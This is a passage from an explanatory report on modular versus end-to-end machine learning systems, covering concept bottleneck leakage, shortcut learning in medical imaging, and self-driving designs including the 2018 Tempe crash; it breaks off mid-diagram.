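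*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules do this. The researchers gave the system the correct program for each sentence, but in the basic version, training rewarded only the final true-or-false answer. Experts marked what each module should have selected in 536 examples, and the researchers calculated an F1 score for the modules' selections against the experts' marks.

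| Version of the system | Correct final answers | F1 of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| "Count" also receives image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" receives only the selections and their positions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with irrelevant words hidden from each module | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same as row two, with "find" and "filter" first trained on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| All of these changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

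The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among objects that a separate detector had proposed. The system in the top row answered nearly as well as a single network without modules (71.7%), but its modules mostly didn't do what their names suggested. Checking its "find" module for artifacts would have revealed little about how the system reached its answers.

The top row's "count" module received image features as well as the selected objects, so it could bypass the interface and find and filter the objects itself. In one example, it counted correctly even though the output of "find" was meaningless for most of the objects. The information bound doesn't apply to such a system because information from the image can reach the answer without passing through the selections.

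Leakage between words caused another problem. Language models represent each word in a way that depends on the words around it, so in the phrase "red car", the representation of "car" may also contain "red". A "find" module that should select all cars could then select only the red ones, leaving nothing for "filter" to filter out. Hiding the other words prevents this leakage.

Supervising the modules also helped in a second experiment, which used questions about written passages. The researchers added training labels for the modules that pick out numbers and dates. The modules' average error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the system answered questions slightly better. When they trained the system on questions about the largest value and tested it on questions about the smallest, the added supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

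But in the experiments with photographs, systems with more faithful modules did no better on new kinds of sentence, and the least faithful system tended to do best. A developer therefore can't assume that a system with readable steps will be more robust. During development, choosing the version with the most correct answers would also have meant choosing the one with the least faithful modules.

### Different divisions with the same answers

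A system's answers may fit several accounts of what its modules do. Suppose the lung module measures cloudiness, x₁, and fluid, x₂, and the diagnosis module adds them up. Suppose a second system's lung module passes on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its diagnosis module uses only the first number. The two systems score every patient identically, but in the second, neither number passed between the modules measures cloudiness or fluid alone.

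Sanyal (2025), in *Modular Jets for Supervised Pipelines*, shows that this is always possible when both modules are linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums. Write the first module as a matrix H and the second as a list of weights w, so that the score for input x is wᵀHx. For any invertible matrix Q,

wᵀHx = (wᵀQ⁻¹)(QHx).

Replacing H with QH and wᵀ with wᵀQ⁻¹ changes the values passed across the interface but not the final answers, so no test of those answers can distinguish the two versions, whichever hospital's data it uses.

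The remedy is to record what crosses the interface. Sanyal calls a module's output, and how it responds to small changes in the input, a "jet". The paper proves that if two linear systems give the same answers and have the same jets, their modules are identical, provided that the inputs vary in every direction and the interface contains no redundant numbers. This identifies the division a system uses, but not whether its developers intended it. Labels for the interface can show whether they did. If radiologists have measured cloudiness and fluid separately, the module that passes on sums and differences will fail when it is tested on its own against those measurements.

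The proof covers only linear modules, but a small experiment with handwritten digits suggests the problem is more general. One system condensed each image into ten numbers with a standard statistical method, and the other used a neural network layer. Both misread about 11% of the digits. When Sanyal made small random changes to the images, the two systems' internal representations responded to partly different directions of change, with a similarity of 0.65 out of 1. When the changes stayed within the ten directions that the statistical method keeps, the similarity was 1.00. An engineer who tried only those changes would have concluded the systems worked the same way, and could have missed a response to an artifact in any other direction.

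### When good modules make a worse system

Even modules that do their intended jobs can make an unreliable system. Suppose the lung module and the diagnosis module are each right for 95% of patients, their errors are independent, and the verdict is right only if both are. The system is then right for

0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

of patients. If the errors never fell on the same patient, the figure would be 90%, and if they always did, it would be 95%. The separate test results don't reveal which of these is the case. The loss grows with the number of modules. Kästner and colleagues mention a version of Baidu's driving system Apollo that contains 18 learned models. If all 18 had to be right at once and each was right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system would be right only 40% of the time. Real systems can tolerate some errors, so this isn't an estimate for Apollo, but it shows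 how little a 95% score for each part would guarantee.

The modules may also do worse together than their separate tests suggest. If developers test the diagnosis module only on radiologists' reports, they don't learn how it handles the lung module's mistakes, which may be unlike any a radiologist would make. They should also test each module on the outputs of the one before it.

It can be hard to say which module caused an error, even when every intermediate output is recorded. Nushi and colleagues studied a system that captions photographs in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). A detector lists the objects it finds, a language model writes 500 possible sentences about them, and a ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one. For one picture, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". As Kästner and colleagues recount, the detector reported a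 blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The language model wrote an odd sentence, and the ranker chose it over the others. Each module contributed to the mistake, and no rule determined which of them should have prevented it.

Correcting a module can also make the final result worse. Another caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer, although the photograph contained no computer. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with a correct list of objects, the new caption included a person who wasn't there. The correct list gave more weight to the bear's glasses, and the language model may have scored a person with glasses as more likely than a bear with glasses.

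Nushi and colleagues turned such replacements into a method for finding faults. People correct the output of one module at a time, and the researchers record how the final result changes. This shows which improvements would help before anyone spends months on them. A readable interface makes this possible, because the method works only if people can read and correct what passes between the modules. However, it doesn't trace errors to their source as clearly as in tax software.

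Later modules may also learn to compensate for the mistakes of earlier ones. If the lung module often overlooks faint clouding in the lowest zones, a diagnosis module trained on its reports may learn to suspect pneumonia even when the reports list those zones as clear. A better lung module could then cause false alarms, even though it scores higher on its own test. Developers who replace one module therefore need to test the whole system again, including at hospitals that supplied no training data.

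## Medical systems built from separately checkable parts

Researchers have built real medical systems on the same principle as the invented lung module with its six zone reports. These systems differ mainly in what one part passes to the next, which can be a map of tissues, a cropped image, a list of named findings or a few unnamed numbers. Developers can check this information only as far as someone can say what it should be.

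### A map of the tissue, then a diagnosis

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks to read three-dimensional scans of the retina made with near-infrared light. A mapping network gives each point in the scan one of 15 labels, which cover normal tissues, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A diagnosis network receives only this map and uses it to identify diseases and recommend one of four levels of urgency for seeing a specialist.

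People can check both steps. Experts can draw the tissues on a scan themselves, and a patient's later records show how urgent the case was. On 997 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the system made the wrong recommendation in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scans. A network that went straight from scan to recommendation was also wrong in 5.5%, so dividing the task did not measurably reduce accuracy.

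The researchers then tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, which look quite different.

| Scanner and mapping network | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|
| Original scanner, original network | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| New scanner, original network | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| New scanner, retrained network | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

The maps showed that the mapping network had mislabeled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. The system uses five separately trained copies of this network, and their maps of the same scan differed greatly. An engineer could see this without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

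To repair the system, the researchers drew the tissues on parts of 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the mapping network on old and new scans together. They left the diagnosis network unchanged. Since the errors nearly disappeared, the diagnosis network must already have been able to diagnose these patients once it received good maps. With only 116 patients, the true error rate after the repair could be from about 1% to 9%, still far below 46.6%. On a third type of scanner, six extra scans with hand-drawn tissues reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

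This fault was easy to find because the maps were plainly wrong. A shortcut could be harder to see, since a map has more than enough points to encode which scanner was used. The mapping network learned only from hand-drawn tissues, so its training did not reward it for encoding the scanner. But the diagnosis network learned from the mapping network's output, including its mistakes. If the mapping network regularly made the same small mistake on one scanner's images, and a clinic used that scanner for its most urgent patients, the diagnosis network could learn to treat the mistake as a sign of urgency.

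The design also depends on the map containing everything a diagnosis requires. De Fauw and colleagues note that one label per point may be too little for diseases that show up in fine texture or in degrees of inflammation. They suggest adding more labels or continuous measurements. Either change would also create more ways for artifacts to pass through the map and affect the diagnosis.

### Cutting out the lungs

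Many COVID-19 researchers used a simpler division, in which one network finds the lungs on an X-ray and another classifies what is inside them. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this division in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. They collected 2,678 chest X-rays from eight sources, showing COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia or normal lungs. They trained three types of classifier on the complete images, and again on images with everything outside the lungs blacked out.

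The researchers combined the saliency maps of all the test images. With complete X-rays, the classifiers often relied on the upper corners, where hospitals print notes such as "AP Portable", which indicates a portable machine. With images showing only the lungs, the important regions were mostly in the lungs, and the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83.

The lower score may be more trustworthy, since the classifiers could no longer use the printed notes. However, the change in the saliency maps is weak evidence that they had learned to recognise disease. With the rest of the image blacked out, a classifier has to rely mostly on the part left visible, whatever it has learned.

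Teixeira and colleagues also trained networks to identify an image's source. The average F1 score for the two main sources was 0.93 with complete images and 0.78 with only the lungs. For one of those sources, the score was still 0.91 after the lungs were removed from the images. Some of this performance may come from detecting disease, because most of the COVID-19 images came from one source and most of the normal ones from the other. A network that recognised COVID-19 could therefore guess the source fairly well.

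Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021) provide clearer evidence that cropping is not enough. They cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows near the edges. They then trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using one source of X-rays for each disease.

| Sources of the COVID-19 and pneumonia images | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on other sources |
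|---|---|---|
| A German hospital and the US National Institutes of Health | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Two collections from the Valencia region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The first network's AUC of 0.38 was worse than chance, so it had evidently learned something that tended to predict the wrong disease on the new images. Taking the images of both diseases from one regional health system helped but did not solve the problem, which agrees with what DeGrave and colleagues found in Valencia's data. Ben Ahmed and colleagues didn't report the same test on uncropped images, so we can't tell how much the cropping helped.

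De Fauw and colleagues' eye-scan classifier receives tissue labels instead of pixels, and an expert can check whether those labels are right. A classifier given a cropped image still receives the original pixels, with the contrast, sharpness and compression that the hospital's equipment gave them. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital system from most small regions of an X-ray, including many inside the lungs.

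Developers can check whether a crop contains the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues' lung outlines, for example, scored 0.982 out of 1 for overlap with the reference outlines. But no one has specified what information the classifier should take from the pixels inside the outline, so developers have no correct answer to check it against. A system that crops images therefore needs the same tests for shortcuts as an end-to-end one.

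### Named findings, then a grade

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of concepts and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one to grade arthritis, using 36,369 knee X-rays. One network, the findings network, estimates ten findings radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A small network, the grader, turns these estimates into a severity grade from 0 to 3.

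The researchers trained the two networks in three ways. In *independent* training, the grader learns from radiologists' findings. In *sequential* training, it learns from the output of a finished findings network. In *joint* training, both networks learn together by minimising

error in the grade + λ × error in the findings,

where λ sets how much the findings matter. Koh and colleagues also trained models to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. In one version of the bird test, each species appeared against its own type of background during training, and the researchers then shuffled the backgrounds.

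| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified after backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the end-to-end model. On the bird task, they were less accurate under ordinary conditions but relied less on the background. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in the training images, and the network was less likely to associate them with a particular one. The models still misidentified nearly half the birds when the backgrounds were changed. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

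A doctor who disagrees with a finding can correct it, and the grader then recalculates the grade. In a simulation of this, replacing two of the ten predicted findings with the recorded ones reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

Replacing all ten predicted findings with the recorded ones also helps locate the fault. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) repeated the knee experiment in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and found that an independently trained grader's error was 0.44 with predicted findings and 0.16 with recorded ones. Most of the error came from misread findings, so developers trying to improve the system should work on the findings network.

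#### How a finding can reveal the hospital

A predicted finding can reveal which hospital a patient came from, as the cloudiness score did in the earlier example. Suppose a system predicts the probability of a bone spur and uses only that probability to decide whether arthritis is severe. Hospital A is a surgical centre, so its patients more often have severe arthritis. Each row of the table describes 100 patients.

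| Hospital | Bone spur | Predicted probability of a spur | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 95 |
| A | No | 0.2 | 60 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 60 |
| B | No | 0.1 | 5 |

If we count any probability above 0.5 as a spur, the findings network is right about every patient. But its probabilities are 0.1 higher at hospital A, so they also reveal the hospital.

A grader that knew only whether there was a spur would call only the patients with spurs severe. It would grade 155 + 135 = 290 of the 400 patients correctly, or 72.5%. A grader that receives the probabilities can call a patient severe if the probability is above 0.15, which grades 310 patients correctly, or 77.5%. Joint training rewards this small shift in the probabilities because it makes the grades more accurate and barely affects the score for findings.

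The leakage does harm at a new hospital whose scanner resembles A's but whose patients resemble B's. The system gives patients there without a spur a probability of 0.2, so it calls them all severe, although only 5% are.

It also breaks the correction mechanism. Suppose a doctor at hospital A correctly agrees with the system that a patient has no spur, and enters a probability of 0. The verdict changes from "severe" to "not severe", even though the doctor has only confirmed the system's finding.

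#### Tests that expose leakage

Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when they set λ very low. Replacing that model's findings with the recorded ones made its grades slightly worse.

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by giving each knee model only one finding. A single finding predicts the grade poorly, and its recorded value alone gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever finding they used, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. Their value for the finding must have contained a lot of information about the grade beyond the finding itself. Independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as the recorded finding, so the leakage came mainly from joint training.

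*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage on photographs of everyday objects. Because the test examines a retrained copy, it shows whether a design can leak information through its concepts, but not how much a particular finished model does.

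*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how well the answer can be predicted from the model's values for the least relevant concepts with how well it can be predicted from their true values. It notes that leakage can be hard to detect because it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested two models on images of simple shapes. Both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the final answers. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

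Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with a *concepts-task leakage* score. For one concept, it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ is the predicted one, y is the final label, I is the information that one gives about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the bone-spur example, the true finding removes 15.4% of the uncertainty about severity and the predicted probability removes 36.7%, so the score is about 0.21. A companion score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts contain about each other.

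In eight experiments, models with higher concepts-task scores tended to do worse after their concepts were corrected. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest was for photographs of skin lesions, the only medical images in the study, so a low concepts-task score is less reassuring for those images. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and have tested it mainly on artificial data.

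A score near zero can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated concepts-task scores for four designs, of which three scored between 0.05 and 0.11 and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information. The score should therefore be used only after checking that the answer depends on the concepts.

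The score also doesn't show what information leaked. In the bone-spur example, the extra information identifies the hospital, but a probability that also reflected a narrowed joint, a real sign of arthritis, could get the same score. To tell these cases apart, developers could take patients with the same recorded findings and grades and try to predict each patient's hospital from the model's probabilities.

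#### Blocking leakage or completing the list

The most direct remedy is to round each finding to yes or no and train the two networks independently. In the bone-spur example, 0.1 and 0.2 both become "no", so the finding no longer reveals the hospital, and accuracy returns to 72.5%. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models of this kind. Giving the findings more weight in joint training also reduced leakage, but never to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through.

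As with the traffic-sign modules, the prediction of each finding can still rely on its own shortcut, and rounding doesn't prevent that. Margeloiu and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in the bird models, where saliency maps for the wing pattern covered the whole bird even after independent training.

Rounding also removes useful information if the list of findings is incomplete. A joint can be badly damaged in ways the list doesn't include, and a model that receives only the listed findings can't take that damage into account. Parisini and colleagues identify incomplete lists as one of the main causes of leakage, because leaking the missing information can improve the model's predictions.

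In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to complete the list of concepts used to diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. They used the records of 1,953 intensive-care patients. Their original concepts came from measurements such as organ-failure scores. To add more, they had a language model read the doctors' notes and answer yes-or-no questions about conditions such as pneumonia and heart failure. Performance improved by 8–10%, and the researchers report less leakage.

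They argue that the notes are a safe source because doctors wrote them independently of the labels, but a clinician assigned the labels after reading the same kinds of notes. One of the new concepts was also the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is nearly the same as the label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading the diagnosis in the notes. Measuring performance again without that concept would help show whether it does.

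#### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs some leakage. In the bird task, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy as the list got shorter. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the model remains accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts. To encourage this, training should minimise the error that remains after every concept is corrected.

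The argument is persuasive about accuracy, but this definition of "benign" doesn't exclude shortcuts. If the arthritis grader received a rounded finding and, through a separate channel, the hospital's identity, correcting the finding would usually improve the grade. The leakage would then count as benign, even though the grade would still depend on the hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to solve it.

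Doctors are also unlikely to correct every finding. Suppose a grade is the sum of two findings, both of which should be 1, and the findings network reports 2 and 0. The total is right by luck, so a doctor who corrects only the 2 makes it wrong.

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues studied such cases in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that corrections can increase a model's error by any amount, even when the model comes as close as you like to meeting the conditions proposed for benign leakage. In their experiments, training for the case where every concept is corrected did not reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the error made such increases substantially rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

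### Separate spaces for disease and confounder

*Feature disentanglement* trains one network to represent the disease separately from a known confounder. Müller and Berens compared several versions, most of which condense each image into four numbers. Two of these, called the disease space, predict the disease, and the other two predict the confounder. Training penalises any statistical dependence between the two pairs.

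Developers can use a probe to check whether the two numbers in the disease space still encode the confounder. But nobody can tell whether the numbers are right just by looking at them, as a radiologist can with a bone spur.

The benchmark used the chest X-rays in which effusion matched the patient's sex 95% of the time, handwritten digits with thin or thick strokes, and eye scans. The eye task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the researchers created an artifact by filtering some fine detail out of certain scans. The table gives results for test sets that reversed the link with the confounder. In the last column, 50% would mean that the disease space contains no usable information about sex.

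| Training | AUC for effusion | AUC for drusen | Sex predicted correctly from the disease space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalanced data | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced data | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

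As before, rebalancing means repeating the rare combinations of disease and confounder. Adversarial training uses a single space and rewards the network when a second classifier fails to detect the confounder in that space. The methods in the last four rows use different measures of dependence between the two spaces.

The best methods didn't lose accuracy on the standard test sets, where all the methods had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99 for drusen. For effusion, the best separation methods improved results about as much as rebalancing alone did on every test set. Probes found more information about sex in the disease space after rebalancing alone than after separation, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis used that information. Separation helped most clearly in the eye scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC on the reversed set from 0.90 to 0.98.

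Distance correlation helped little with effusion without rebalancing, possibly because the penalty conflicts with the task. If 95% of the patients with effusion are men and 95% of the others are women, a perfect effusion detector and a perfect sex detector will agree most of the time. Their outputs are then statistically dependent even if neither detector uses a shortcut, so the penalty pushes both away from correct answers. Rebalancing removes this conflict. But the mutual-information method did well without rebalancing, so the conflict can't be the whole explanation.

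Maximum mean discrepancy did worse than ordinary training on the standard effusion test, with an AUC of 0.74. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. The formula they used points to a more basic problem, which is that minimizing it doesn't ensure the two spaces are independent. It compares the overall distribution of values in each space and is smallest when the distributions are the same, so two identical copies of the same numbers would minimize it despite being completely dependent. Consistent with this, combining the method with rebalancing left the eye-scan artifact 96% predictable from the disease space.

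The mutual-information method took much longer to train than distance correlation with rebalanced data. Training took 52 minutes instead of three on the chest X-rays, and more than eight hours instead of three minutes on the digits.

All these methods helped most when the link in the training data was very strong. On the digits, they made little difference until the link reached about 85%. Each experiment also dealt with just one known confounder. Müller and Berens warn that a model prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another, and a test that finds no information about sex in the disease space would not detect whether that space had come to depend on the scanner.

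### What the extra labels cost

All these systems need the diagnoses or grades that an end-to-end model would need. Their parts require further labels:

| Design | Extra labels for training |
|---|---|
| Tissue map (De Fauw and colleagues) | Tissues drawn on about 3 of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans |
| Cropped lungs (Teixeira and colleagues) | Lung outlines for 1,645 X-rays, partly from existing datasets |
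| Named findings (Koh and colleagues) | Ten findings for every X-ray |
| Separate spaces (Müller and Berens) | The confounder for every image |

Drawing the tissue maps on only a few slices per scan took about as much work as drawing them for 21 complete scans. The mapping network then processed the 14,884 scans that the researchers used to train the diagnosis network. Lung outlines can take even less work. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used a network that others had already trained to find lungs, and discarded crops that had obviously failed.

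Labeling named findings takes the most work per image, but it can reduce the number of images needed. Koh and colleagues' sequential model matched the end-to-end knee model with about a quarter of the data. Each X-ray needed eleven labels instead of one, so the total number of labels was about 2.75 times as large. This may be worthwhile when a doctor is already looking at the image and new patients are hard to find.

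Confounders that the hospital already records, such as sex, take almost no work to label, but something like chest drains takes much more.

The amount of work also depends on what must be redone when the equipment changes. For the second scanner, De Fauw and colleagues needed tissue drawings on 527 slices but no new referral decisions for training.

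## Self-driving systems built from separately checkable parts

A self-driving car has more steps between its sensors and its actions than a diagnostic system does, so developers have more places to divide the work. They have long built cars with and without such divisions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a small 1989 network that turned a coarse camera image and laser distance readings directly into a steering direction. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites Stanley, which won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, as an example of the classic design, a chain of software modules.

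### The classic chain

In the classic design, each module passes its results to the next, and engineers can compare these results with something they know independently:

| Module | What it passes on | What engineers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Type, position and speed of each object, plus lanes and traffic lights | Objects that people or more precise sensors have located in the same recording |
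| Prediction | Likely paths of other road users | Where those road users went in the next few seconds |
| Planning | A path for the car | Traffic rules, distances to other road users, human driving |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | How closely the car followed the planned path |

Predictions are easy to check because the recording shows what happened next. Planning is harder to check because a scene may allow several good paths. As with the captioning system, engineers can correct the list of objects and see whether the planner still produces a bad path.

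Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on only a box around each object and a label for its type, without the context. A pedestrian looking at the car and one looking at a phone might produce identical boxes. But passing on so little also excludes artifacts such as billboards, unless they change the detector's output.

The perception part of a self-driving system can also learn shortcuts. Tang and colleagues included a component in CausalVAD to stop the object classifier from relying on things that often appear near an object instead of on the object itself.

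### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct what the system had detected and predicted.

The system predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. These are the main entries in the log:

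| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
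| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. The car was still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped from 45 mph in about 42 metres, even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. But the system did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The system was also designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

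The human operator had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The logs helped investigators find that the system had tracked the woman but kept discarding the history that would have shown her crossing the road. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

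Knowing each module's job did not prevent the failure. A prediction module could pass every test that used stable labels and still fail when the classifier kept changing its label for an object. The design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as the reason the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Pedestrians are often near crosswalks but don't have to be, so this assumption had the same weakness as a learned shortcut, even though it was designed in. The logs record classifications but not the features behind them, so we can't tell from them whether the classifier had also learned shortcuts from its data.

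### The case for a single network

Tesla replaced its modular system with one network that turns camera images and other inputs into driving commands. Its head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), conceded in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the modular approach was much easier to debug. But he argued that the interface between perception and planning is poorly defined and can lose critical information, including how uncertain the system is about what it has detected.

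In two of Elluswamy's examples, the car waits for chickens to finish crossing the road but goes around geese that are standing still. In a written version of the talk, reproduced in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), he argues that it is hard to define categories that would pass the animals' intentions from perception to planning. He also argues that some choices are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or go around it in an empty oncoming lane.

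Mistakes can also accumulate in a chain of separate parts. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to the wrong path and then a collision. In an end-to-end model, training can use an error in the final driving command to adjust every earlier layer. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that this optimises "the entire network holistically". But this training can also teach the early layers to pass on an artifact that helps predict what human drivers did.

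Elluswamy warns of *spurious correlations*, another term for such misleading links. He estimates that 30 seconds of driving gives the network about two billion pieces of input, from which it must produce two outputs, steering and acceleration. To address the danger, Tesla selects unusual and varied scenes from the 500 years of driving that he says its customers do every day.

This could help if the artifact no longer predicts the right action in the selected scenes, as repeating the rare combinations did for chest X-rays. Adding data without selecting for this may not help, as the stopped cars in the CARLA simulator showed.

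Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also uses a single network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a car will always meet situations missing from its training data and must be able to generalise. He says Wayve demonstrated a Nissan car to journalists in Tokyo four months after first driving there.

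Driving in a new city is somewhat like an external test of a medical model. But the demonstration gives no failure rate, and a model that mostly continues the car's current motion could do that as well in Tokyo as in London.

### What the companies say about inspection

Elluswamy says engineers can prompt Tesla's network to show which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, identify traffic lights and road edges, or explain a decision in words. He also says these outputs are auxiliary and only the control actions ultimately matter in the car.

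These auxiliary outputs help engineers find things the network has failed to detect. But like a probe in a medical model, they don't show whether the network uses what it detects to make decisions. A network can correctly identify a red light and still brake only because the car ahead is braking. To test whether the light affects braking, engineers would have to change the light while keeping the other car's behavior the same.

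Kendall says it is no longer true that end-to-end models are impossible to interpret, because good tools now exist for understanding how they reason. His answer includes no example of such a tool revealing a shortcut. He also considers it naive to expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's action to a single line of code. That seems reasonable, but to detect a shortcut, engineers only need to know whether changing a suspected artifact changes the driving.

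Explanations in words are easy to read, but several studies suggest that they may have little to do with the driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that give reasons before choosing a path. They edited a model's reasons, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and left the camera images alone. Since any change of wording might disturb a model, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

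effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase.

If the edit moved the path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.4 metres, the change of meaning would account for only 0.1 metres. Changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking out the camera images. The researchers also erased the objects that some of the models had named as their reasons, then reran the models to see whether the explanation and the path changed together. They conclude from both tests that the models' reasons are only weakly connected to their driving.

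*CausalDriveBench* (2026) made more drastic edits, giving models reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) instead trained its own models without some of the information. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, but removing the car's motion and navigation information lowered them sharply, which fits the earlier evidence on ego status.

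Manalu and colleagues didn't test Tesla's or Wayve's models, whose explanations might be more closely tied to their driving. The companies could find out with the same kind of test.

### Designs between the two extremes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, rejects building a driving system either from many small modules or as a single black box. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), it describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain as a system grows. It also says that it is hard to understand how a network makes decisions when it goes straight from pixels to steering.

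An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the design in more detail. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
cameras, lidar, radar --> sensor encoder --> objects ----+

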